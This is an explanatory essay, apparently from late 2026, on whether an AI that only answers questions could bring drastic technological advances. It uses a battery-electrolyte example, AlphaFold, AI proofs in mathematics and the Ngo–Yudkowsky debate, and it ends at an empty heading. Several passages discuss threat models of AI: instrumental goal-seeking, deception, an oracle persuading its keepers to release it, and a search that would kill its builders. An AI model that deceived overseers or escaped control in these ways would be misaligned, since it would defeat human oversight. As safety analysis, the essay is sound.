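# Could an AI that only answers questions, with no goals of its own, make drastic technological advances?

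## What would an AI that answers questions but wants nothing be?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to people's questions. It sends no emails, moves no machinery and spends no money, so it can change the world only through the people who read its answers. The idea is attractive because many people worry about AI systems that pursue goals. A capable system with almost any goal has some reason to gather resources, avoid shutdown and mislead anyone who might interfere, because these things help it achieve nearly any other goal. Researchers call them instrumental goals. A system with no goals would have no such reasons. If it could still answer very hard questions in science and engineering, people might use it to get new materials, medicines and machines without having to trust its intentions. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2012 about whether anyone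 could build such a system and how safe it would be.

Suppose a battery maker asks an oracle for a cheap electrolyte that does not burn. The electrolyte is the liquid that carries charged atoms between a battery's two electrodes. In most lithium-ion cells it is a lithium salt dissolved in flammable organic solvents, which is one reason damaged phone and car batteries burn so fiercely. Chemists know plenty of liquids that do not burn, but it is hard to find one that also conducts well, survives thousands of recharges in contact with both electrodes, works in winter and costs little.

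A full answer would specify the salt, solvents and additives in the liquid, and their proportions. It would predict the liquid's conductivity, its freezing point and the range of voltages over which it stays stable, and explain why it should form a protective film on the negative electrode rather than slowly corrode it. The battery maker would also need a way to produce the ingredients by the tonne, a cost estimate, and a warning about any toxic gases that an overheated cell would give off. The answer would list the laboratory tests to run, in order, with the results that would show the proposal to be wrong, and give a confidence level for each claim. It might run to hundreds of pages, and people would still have to mix the liquid and test it in cells.

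### How developers make a language model

The nearest thing to an oracle in wide use is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the error, repeating this an enormous number of times.

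Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network receives text from a large fixed collection and predicts the next word or part of a word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's predictions do not affect the collection. If the next word in an old chemistry paper is "carbonate", it stays "carbonate" whatever the model predicts. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in a plausible way. Given the battery maker's question, a base model might produce a decent answer. It might just as well produce four more exam questions in the same style, or a confident forum post by someone who knows no chemistry, since all of these follow such questions in real text.

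Developers then refine the base model. They usually show it worked examples of the behaviour they want, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. Much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science comes from models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

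*Goals Without Authors*, a post from LawZero, the non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names a possible source of unwanted goals in each of two training stages. Pretraining rewards a model for matching existing text, and because human writing is full of people pursuing goals, a model that imitates the writing may also imitate the pursuit. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, may then strengthen that behavior.

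The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Anything more comes from a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, feeds results back to it and may connect it to tools such as a web browser or a laboratory robot. A scaffold for the electrolyte problem could be quite short. It would prompt the model for the next useful step. If the reply was an order for chemicals, the scaffold would place the order. If the reply was an experiment, it would send the instructions to the robot, paste the measurements into the next prompt and repeat the process until some mixture passed the flame test. The model would have the same weights as when it answered questions in a chat window.

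With that loop around it, the model becomes part of an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. LawZero calls this kind of agency explicit because an engineer put it there and anyone who reads the code can find the loop. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. The case for an oracle without goals depends on the system having neither kind of agency.

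### Oracles and tools

An AI that is only allowed to answer questions is called an oracle, a name that LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea a long academic treatment. It starts from the premise that human intelligence is probably not an upper limit for machines, and that a far more intelligent system with flawed goals could steer the future toward those goals. It then examines whether restricting such a system to answering questions would help. The paper concentrates on control, including physical isolation (known as boxing), the chance that the oracle would talk its keepers into releasing it, and which questions are safe to ask. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. An oracle in this sense can still have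 goals of its own, because only its output is restricted.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that discussions of this sort had missed a simpler possibility. Karnofsky explored it with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn in a dialogue that GiveWell (2011) published, and stated it more fully a year later in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build an AI agent with goals friendly to humanity. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012), a reposted part of that critique, uses Google Maps as the model for advanced AI. The program considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting to see another. Google Maps plans routes far better than its users do, but it has no reason to trick anyone into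 taking one.

Karnofsky boiled the contrast with an agent down to two lines of instructions:

| | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | From the data in hand, calculate which action scores highest on some measure | Show the user that action, its likely effects and the other high scorers |
| Agent | Make the same calculation | Carry the action out |

For the battery maker, the tool prints a ranked table of candidate liquids, while the agent orders the top one. Their calculations may be equally clever. But neither of the tool's two instructions is to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky argued that it is a category error to say such a program "wants" something. It may malfunction by misreading a question and ranking a bad option first, but it would not be scheming. Karnofsky also observed that nearly all existing software runs this way or can easily be set to, and guessed, without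 great confidence, that intelligence in general divides into scoring the options and then executing one.

Karnofsky had already heard three objections in conversation. Some people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and therefore to be an agent. Karnofsky doubted this, and thought that engineers could in any case put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Others pointed out that good answers need fresh data and that gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given; if it lacks the freezing points of three solvents, it can report that and recommend measuring them. The last objection was that somebody would build agents anyway, to gain power over rivals. Karnofsky did not deny this, but saw it as a reason for security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to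 apply any theory of friendly goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's leading theorist, answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he placed the proposal in a familiar category, "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". He had warned in an earlier post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a powerful optimiser without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Karnofsky had tried to keep the categories apart, because the oracles in the institute's discussions were either confined to a box or carefully built to want to be helpful, while a tool was supposed to have no desires at all. The terms do differ, since an oracle is defined by its output, which is answers, while a tool AI computes and displays options for a person to use or discard, and does not carry them out. An oracle that displays its options for inspection is therefore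 also a tool AI, but a system could have an agenda and still be an oracle.

The Google Maps comparison rests on a partly outdated assumption, that a programmer can see where the calculation stops and the execution starts, and can leave the execution out. In a system built on a language model, the scaffold (the code around the model) still separates displaying an answer from acting on it. But no programmer wrote what happens inside the network before it displays anything, and LawZero compares the result more to a trained animal than to ordinary software. Karnofsky conceded that some paths to general AI might rule out a tool mode, such as a black-box copy of a human mind. A network trained on human writing is far from such a copy, but much closer to one than a route planner is.

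### Three meanings of "non-agentic"

People who call an AI "non-agentic" may mean that it has no way to act on the world, that nobody trained it to achieve outcomes, or that it does not behave as if it were pursuing any. An AI can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

An oracle in a sealed room has almost no means of acting but may still be trying to get out. A base model that has only been pretrained has never been rewarded for achieving anything. But if a prompt sets up a character with a plan, the model will often write what that character would do next, and if a scaffold carries out the text, the plan goes ahead. Conversely, a model with full control of a laboratory may only run the experiments a chemist has listed. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a post by an author who signs as Steve and now calls it old and partly mistaken, uses two of these meanings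 when it describes the box around an oracle as a second layer of protection. The first layer is that a well-designed oracle would not use an internet connection even if it had one.

The claim about conduct requires a definition of a goal that does not depend on a system's internals. In the behavioural sense, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps bringing about from many starting points and despite obstacles. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, in a small way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical version when discussing how one might recognise intention: the system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. Suppose an oracle answered a thousand unrelated questions about batteries, paints and fertilisers, and together the answers steadily made the world dependent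 on one obscure chemical plant. Creating that dependence would count as a goal of the oracle, even if nobody could find anything resembling a wish in its weights.

LawZero has published a more exact account of agency. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, rest it on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display weights; a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
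- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that fits the preference.
- **Intelligence** is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. LawZero plans to raise intelligence as far as possible while limiting the other two.

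The examples show that "goal-directed", the middle term, covers a wide range of systems. A chess engine is goal-directed, since it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, is not goal-directed if its training only pushes it towards the probabilities that the data support. If the training gives one category double weight, then on this account the classifier has a preference. A spam filter trained that way favours one verdict, but it would have no goal in the behavioural sense, because it does not work around obstacles to bring anything about. Fornasiere and colleagues also count a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text as not goal-directed, but note that a scaffold or reinforcement learning can easily make it goal-directed. They judge these cases largely by what the training rewarded. Much of the dispute over oracles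 is about whether a system's behaviour always matches what its training rewarded.

Affordances alone cannot settle the dispute. According to LawZero, a brilliant, strongly motivated system with no affordances could not affect the world. An oracle always has at least one, because it is only worth building if people read its answers and act on them. The more useful its answers are, the more it can affect the world this way. An oracle's safety therefore has to depend mostly on what it was trained for and how it behaves.

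### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for a question-answering system without goals comes down to five claims.

1. **Answers can suffice for drastic technological advances.** If a system can state a good enough recipe for the electrolyte, people can do the rest. The objection here is practical. Much of engineering consists of trying things, and an answer can draw only on what someone has already measured or what the system can work out from it.

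2. **Skill at answering does not require goals.** A system could find the recipe without pursuing anything. Critics object on conceptual grounds: to search a vast space of possibilities for the few that work is already most of what pursuing a goal consists of. This was the centre of a 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

3. **Training on answers need not instil goals.** Even if a system without goals is possible, developers have to arrive at one by a training process that they only partly understand. The objection is largely empirical, and appeals to what real models have picked up from human text and from rewards. Scientist AI, the design by Bengio and colleagues for a system that estimates probabilities and has no stake in outcomes, is an attempt to meet it.

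4. **Without goals there is no motive to deceive.** A system that gains nothing from a false answer has no reason to give one. Many critics accept this and dispute its importance. An answer can be wrong, or fall into the wrong hands, or change the very thing it predicts, and do great damage with no motive behind it.

5. **People can keep the system in that role.** Developers would have to refrain from wrapping the oracle in a loop and giving it tools, and so would their competitors and anyone who stole a copy. The objection is economic and political. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in Steve's summary, that agents do more, better and faster, so the incentive to build them would remain even if safe oracles existed.

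These objections threaten different parts of the proposal. If answers alone cannot advance a technology very far, an oracle may be safe, but it will not do what its advocates hope. If skill brings goals with it, the problem is worse, because the most useful oracles would have the most reason to mislead. A flaw in the claim about training would be less decisive, since a different training method might fix it. And if people cannot resist turning oracles into agents, even a perfect oracle protects the world only until its owners convert it.

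## Could answers alone bring drastic technological advances?

An oracle is useful to the extent that a good answer leaves people with only routine work to do. That depends on what it takes to find the answer and to notice if it is wrong. Proofs and algorithms need only thought, and a reader can check them at a desk. Many designs, such as the shape of an aircraft wing, also need simulation, which is only as reliable as the equations it uses. Other questions, such as how a new ship's paint will look after ten winters at sea, have no reliable answer until someone takes a new measurement.

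Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that checking answers takes far more time and work for some of these kinds of question than for others. Software can accept a mathematical proof, or return a detailed list of errors, within seconds. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation on a new material takes hours and gives only a proxy for the material's stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

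### What one answer could settle about the electrolyte

Bisht and colleagues put battery electrolytes near the hard end of this range. Their example is a solid electrolyte, but the battery maker's liquid one raises much the same difficulties. The AI could base some parts of a full answer on calculation and existing records, but other parts would be little better than informed guesses.

| Part of the answer | What the oracle could base it on | What people would still have to do |
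|---|---|---|
| Cost and production route | Published recipes and price lists | Make a trial batch and look for impurities |
| Conductivity and freezing point | Simulated motion of the molecules, data on similar liquids | Measure a small sample, which takes hours |
| Safe voltage range | Quantum-mechanical calculations on single molecules | Test the liquid against real electrodes, whose surfaces can speed up its breakdown |
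| Resistance to fire | Records of similar liquids | Hold a flame to it, then overheat and puncture whole cells |
| Protective film on the negative electrode | Comparison with known additives, partial simulation | Run cells, open them and examine the film |
| Life over thousands of recharges | Extrapolation from known cells | Charge and discharge cells for months |

The film and the lifetime decide whether the battery maker has a product, and they are the hardest to calculate. The film builds up over hours and weeks from fragments of broken molecules, but a simulation detailed enough to follow chemical bonds breaking usually covers billionths of a second. The lifetime test is slow because it repeats the same cycle many times. If a charge and discharge take three hours, a thousand of them take 125 days. A laboratory can heat the cells to age them faster, but heat speeds up some reactions more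 than others, so the cells may fail in a way they never would in a car.

A single answer might still help a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the oracle narrows thousands of possible liquids to forty, and the battery maker tests all forty side by side. After 125 days, most of the cells have swollen with gas. The oracle reads the measurements, traces the gas to one additive and proposes forty new mixtures. If it takes three such rounds to find a liquid that works, the project lasts a little over a year. A team of chemists who guess less well might need thirty rounds, which would take more than ten years. The oracle would save time mainly by reducing the number of rounds, without doing any of the lab work itself.

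### What narrow predictors have achieved

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is probably the best example of a large gain from answers alone. Proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells, and what a protein does depends on how its chain of amino acids folds. AlphaFold takes in the amino acid sequence and predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape, and it has no goal in the behavioural sense.

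*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) reports that finding a single protein's shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohli is an insider, as the head of DeepMind's science programme, but the main facts are well known. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, led its field in 2018 but was not accurate enough for scientific use. Its successor reached atomic accuracy in the field's standard test in 2020. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that biologists have catalogued, and over three million scientists in 190 countries have used them. Two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

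Predicting protein structures suited AlphaFold's method unusually well because success was easy to measure and laboratories had already spent decades measuring structures it could learn from. AlphaFold drew far more out of those results than people had managed to. But it answers only part of what a drug maker needs to know. According to Kohli, how proteins change shape and what roles they can play are still open questions.

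In 2019, Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used a program to search a digital library of molecules. Within hours it picked out one that researchers had studied as a diabetes drug and then dropped. No one had asked whether the molecule could work as an antibiotic, but it proved to be a potent one, active against drug-resistant bacteria.

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), another DeepMind system, gives answers that are harder to check. It predicts which arrangements of atoms would make a stable crystal. Its training data included about 20,000 stable materials known from experiments and 28,000 from conventional calculations. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and rated 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. More than 500 were possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries, 25 times as many as researchers had reported before. Kohli estimates that the release provided 800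 years' worth of scientific progress in a day.

That estimate counts predictions as progress, and most of the predictions remain untested. When DeepMind published the list in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 2.2 million structures, or about one in 3,000. This confirms that GNoME can find real materials, and the figure is not a failure rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. A 2024 review by the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri is more damaging. They asked whether the proposed structures were new, possible to make with current technology and useful. Bisht and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority failed on at least one count.

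DeepMind used GNoME to look for stable materials, and a computer can estimate stability, but the battery maker needs something that a factory can produce and a customer will buy. Kohli accepts that laboratories must still make and test the promising candidates. Bisht and colleagues add that very few computer-generated candidates for solid electrolytes have reached an experimental test of any size.

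### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Completing a mathematical proof requires no laboratory, and AI systems have produced a series of remarkable results in mathematics. Their methods ranged from answering a single question to a huge coordinated effort, and it is not always clear which method produced a given result.

The clearest example of one question and one answer came before the autumn. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that "a straightforward query to a chatbot" resolved a geometry conjecture that people had failed to resolve for 80 years. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

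A single answer from an AI can come from a very long search. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, guess that each result took between one and 20 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Twenty million tokens would fill about 150 novels.

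OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model solved roughly one in eleven, some only in part. About 42% of the results came with a full proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. A low success rate does little harm when a computer can pick out the correct proofs, but it matters more with batteries, where testing each wrong answer uses up a cell and takes several months.

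Two of the October papers concern calculations that computers do constantly. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples, where log *n* is roughly the number of times one can halve *n* before reaching one. OpenAI's model found a method that takes slightly fewer steps, and a similarly improved method for multiplying whole numbers with *n* digits. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as *n* times log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a billion samples the old method takes about 30 billion steps, and by that formula, ignoring constant factors, the new one saves about a hundredth of a step. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls the improvement real only in a very theoretical sense.

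OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the October results, so the batch averages are weak evidence of how much effort these two took. At least one other paper, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

The November result on the Fourier transform was larger. It concerns a model of computing in which every step takes a weighted sum of two earlier values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the least possible number of steps in that model is close to *n* times the square root of log *n*. For a billion samples, again ignoring constant factors, the number of steps would fall from 30 billion to between five and six billion. An outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof, but how OpenAI's model arrived at it is less clear.

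The minimum spanning tree algorithm is better documented. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, such as the power lines between a group of towns. For decades computer scientists had wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified and simplified the work. They had run the model at a mixture of two effort settings, which suggests they made more than one request, though they don't say how many.

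In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator moves the points of a space around, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat space inside it that the operator maps into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator has an eigenvector, and the line through it is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, the best-behaved kind of infinite-dimensional space. An internal Claude model constructed an operator for which it does not. For *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three separate checking programs,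 which all accepted it. According to the audit, Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. It is unclear whether the model needed one long answer or thousands of attempts.

The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used a long AI run to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes an in-house research system that ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. The system later improved the result twice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026) that AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the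 formal proof. A PSI researcher reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not know how much PSI's system contributed and how much came from the model inside it.

The most extreme example is OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, in The New York Times, reports that the work used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours.

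Even 10,000 agents that work for 88 hours and then print a proof could count as an oracle, provided the proof is their only output. On that reading, the mathematical results strongly support the first step of the argument, because the proof was all that anyone needed. They offer much weaker support for the idea of a system without goals, because agents in a run that long have to choose what to try, keep notes and start again after failures. Whether such persistence amounts to having goals is a separate dispute.

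These results have also not yet changed any technology. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects some once people understand the ideas, which may take a while. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards one of the theorems in the batch, found its proof "so horribly written" that it was unreadable without AI help. But four specialists soon wrote a clear exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. The proof's main consequence is to rule out a class of quantum speed-ups that, according to Aaronson, most researchers did not expect to exist.

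A single algorithm can become part of many technologies. James Cooley and John Tukey published their fast Fourier transform algorithm in 1965, and Maier notes that it now runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone. Their paper was a few pages of mathematics and required no new experiment, although engineers took decades to build all the machines that use the algorithm.

Answers can also replace very long calculations. The former physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation in particle theory that had a known method but seemed too large to complete. Claude finished it about a month later (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). Much of engineering consists of calculations that people know how to do but lack the resources to carry out.

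### Ten thousand scientists who can only think

In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo offered a thought experiment in which 10,000 leading scientists think 1,000 times faster than normal. Together they would do ten million scientist-years of thinking every calendar year. They seem very likely to come up with something important, even if they could only read, think and write down advice.

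If the scientists worked on the electrolyte problem, more than 340 years would pass for them during the battery maker's 125-day test. They could reanalyse every battery measurement ever published, look for patterns that no single specialist has had time to find, and plan the next round of tests for every result the current one might give. AlphaFold and the discarded diabetes drug suggest that existing data contain a good deal that nobody has noticed. But after perhaps the first century, the scientists would have learned all they could from the literature, and they would still be waiting for the fact they most wanted, which depends on what forms on an electrode during the test.

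Their reading would also have large gaps. Journals publish tidy accounts of successes, and much of what an experienced chemist knows never reaches print. Bisht and colleagues give examples from solid electrolytes. Some published recipes reliably produce unwanted by-products that the papers do not mention. Some impressive conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample rather than the material. Several laboratories may also have tried a whole family of compounds and given up on it without publishing anything, so a system that learned only from the published record would confidently recommend that family.

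This gap matters, but people can narrow it. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on unpublished records of failed syntheses from old notebooks. The program predicted the conditions for making a group of new compounds better than experienced chemists did. A battery maker could likewise give an oracle its own records of failures. Unwritten skill is harder to pass on, because an expert who sees at a glance that a curve has the wrong shape often cannot explain why. Bisht and colleagues suggest filming laboratory work and having experienced researchers annotate it, which would be expensive.

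Another worry is that AI systems all have the same ideas. Bisht and colleagues tested this with 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, using 50 papers on AI for materials research and 52 on biology. In one task, the model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. Similar replies were expected because this task has a definite answer. In the other task, the model read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it, so replies could vary widely. Each model did each task ten times per paper. The researchers then converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the replies were, with 1 being a perfect match.

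On the open-ended task, replies from different companies' models scored 0.64 for the materials papers and repeated replies from one model scored 0.72, so changing the company made only a small difference. For the biology papers, the scores were 0.69 and 0.76. The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of replies contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. For the biology papers, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

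A battery maker who consulted ten oracles might therefore hear about the same few families of compounds ten times. The scores call for some caution, because replies about the same paper share a subject and a vocabulary, which raises the scores, and because ten human specialists might also propose overlapping extensions. Still, people usually guard against one adviser's blind spots by asking another, and the experiment suggests that this protection is weak among current models.

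A good researcher must also drop an idea when the evidence is against it. Bisht and colleagues report that Ríos-García and colleagues studied more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields and found that the AI ignored evidence in 68% of the records and changed its position after a refutation in only 26% of cases. In the electrolyte story, everything after the first round depended on the oracle interpreting the gas measurements correctly and abandoning the additive it had suggested. If it had explained away the swelling instead, the next 125 days would have been wasted.

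Choosing problems is another weakness, though it matters less for oracles than for fully automatic scientists, because people would still choose what to ask. Bisht and colleagues warn that the tool can influence that choice. They cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but that the range of topics covered by science as a whole shrank by almost 5%. Researchers seem to drift towards questions that have plenty of data and answers that are easy to score. A battery maker who did this would pursue conductivity, which is easy to calculate, and neglect cost or recycling.

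People can make up for some of these weaknesses. Bisht and colleagues cite a controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific work, and quality fell under full automation. An oracle fits that arrangement fairly well, because people ask the questions and judge the answers.

Slow experiments would delay an AI agent as much as they would an oracle. An agent with its own robot laboratory would save the hours that people spend reading answers and mixing liquids. That might matter a great deal for a ten-minute test, but very little for measuring a battery's lifetime, since the robot's cells would also take 125 days to test.

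## Does solving hard research problems require having goals?

People who solve hard problems nearly always want something. A chemist who spends ten years developing a battery electrolyte may want a promotion, fewer car fires, or just the answer, and without some such motive she would have given up when the first battery failed. The case for an AI that only answers questions assumes that it could have her skill without having goals. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in two online sessions in September 2021. Yudkowsky has since asked readers not to present any of his points as the main one, because he chooses them to address the other person's doubts.

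### Ngo's case from human evolution

Evolution selected people for staying alive and competing with the rest of their tribe, and hardly at all for doing science. Ngo suggested that when people want power, it is mainly because seeking it resembles what their ancestors did, not because intelligence leads to it. He thought that without the emotions and reward signals that evolution built in, people would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Human scientific ability arose by accident, so it is a lower bar for a machine to reach than human skill at gaining power. Ngo concluded that it should be significantly easier to build a machine that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

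A child also inherits almost none of its parents' knowledge, because the genome has too little room for it. Every generation therefore has to learn about the world from scratch, which Ngo saw as one reason people are so "agentic". A neural network's weights, by contrast, store what it learned in training. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a real difference.

Ngo's example of skill without goals was a theorem prover. One program sets problems and another tries to solve them, and training pushes the setter towards problems that are hard for the solver. After enough rounds, the solver might be far better than any mathematician. Its training would never have involved people or money, so Ngo saw no reason to expect it to have goals about them. He saw GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as some support for this view because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very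 agentic.

His argument does not require the AI to lack agency entirely. He imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that lasted a few hours or days. It might be superb at finding patterns in the results but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because training had never rewarded a long memory. An AI that only ever answered questions might likewise lack many of the traits people need to get what they want in the world.

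This is a claim about comparative advantage, the economists' term for what someone does best relative to the other things they could do. In a summary written after the first session, Ngo predicted that AI would be strongly superhuman at understanding the world before it was strongly superhuman at seeking power. He later suggested judging the gap by asking how much extra reward a system that designs molecular machines would earn by starting to model people, compared with getting better at designing the machines. For the battery maker's oracle, learning how solvents break down should earn far more reward than learning what worries the battery maker. If that stays true for long enough, there will be a period when AI can do superhuman research but is not yet much good at pursuing goals of its own.

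### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered that calling a problem intellectual makes no difference, because every AI output has effects in the world. Suppose an AI designs a molecular machine. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory and a person reading the sequence off a screen and typing it into an email.

Yudkowsky also described a hard problem as having a set of possible inputs *x*, a process *f* that turns each input into a result, and a function *S* that scores results. Solving the problem means finding an *x* for which *S*(*f*(*x*)) is high. For the electrolyte, *x* is a recipe, *f* is chemistry, and *S* gives high scores to liquids that conduct well and do not burn. He claimed that a strong enough search of this kind is dangerous in itself, whether or not the searcher has anything like a desire. He asked people to imagine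 a faulty time machine with no mind, which emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If the death of its builders leads to more paperclips, the machine emits an output that kills them. Any sufficiently thorough search will find the link between dead builders and paperclips, because that link is a fact about the world.

Yudkowsky thinks that research and the pursuit of power require many of the same skills. In his best-known comparison, a system trained to drive red cars very well could also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. His evidence is human history, in which abilities that evolved for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals were enough to develop nuclear power.

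The comparison assumes much of what it is meant to show. A car's paint makes no difference to driving it, but the dispute is about whether designing a molecule and manipulating a chemist are nearly that similar. Yudkowsky admitted that he had had little success explaining what the two skills share. He argued instead that people who don't know how an ability works will overestimate how easily it can be separated from others. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead people to lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex, he said, would assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Since ignorance can lead to either mistake, the argument doesn't settle whether the two skills can be separated.

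Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic would plausibly be much easier to build than other powerful systems. He imagined that the world would immediately be saved by a computer-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers. One plausible though uncertain plan, he thought, would then be to build a shallow mind that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns. Its wide memory and deep search might be enough, even if it never understood mathematics as abstractly as people do. The AI proofs of 2026 therefore do not refute his view, though they do not quite fit it, since several came from general-purpose language models rather than narrow specialist systems.

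Yudkowsky thought science would be much harder to make safe than mathematics. Software can check a proof, but people have to read and judge a scientific answer. Forming scientific hypotheses also requires the AI to model the real world. Choosing an experiment is a kind of planning, because the AI has to find a set-up whose results will show which hypothesis is right. He described an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run as "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". AlphaFold, which learned from decades of existing measurements, belongs in this middle category. The battery maker's oracle would start there too, but would move into active science when it began to propose laboratory tests.

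Part of the disagreement was about what the AI would be used for. Yudkowsky wanted a single feat powerful enough to stop anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he dismissed weaker systems largely because he could think of no such feat within their reach. If a rock could save the world, he remarked, "I can build you a very safe rock." Designing a battery that does not burn is a much more modest task. Someone could accept his view of world-saving feats and still expect safe oracles to improve many technologies. But the more drastic the advance, the closer it comes to requiring the level of capability that worried him.

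### A planner that only writes plans down

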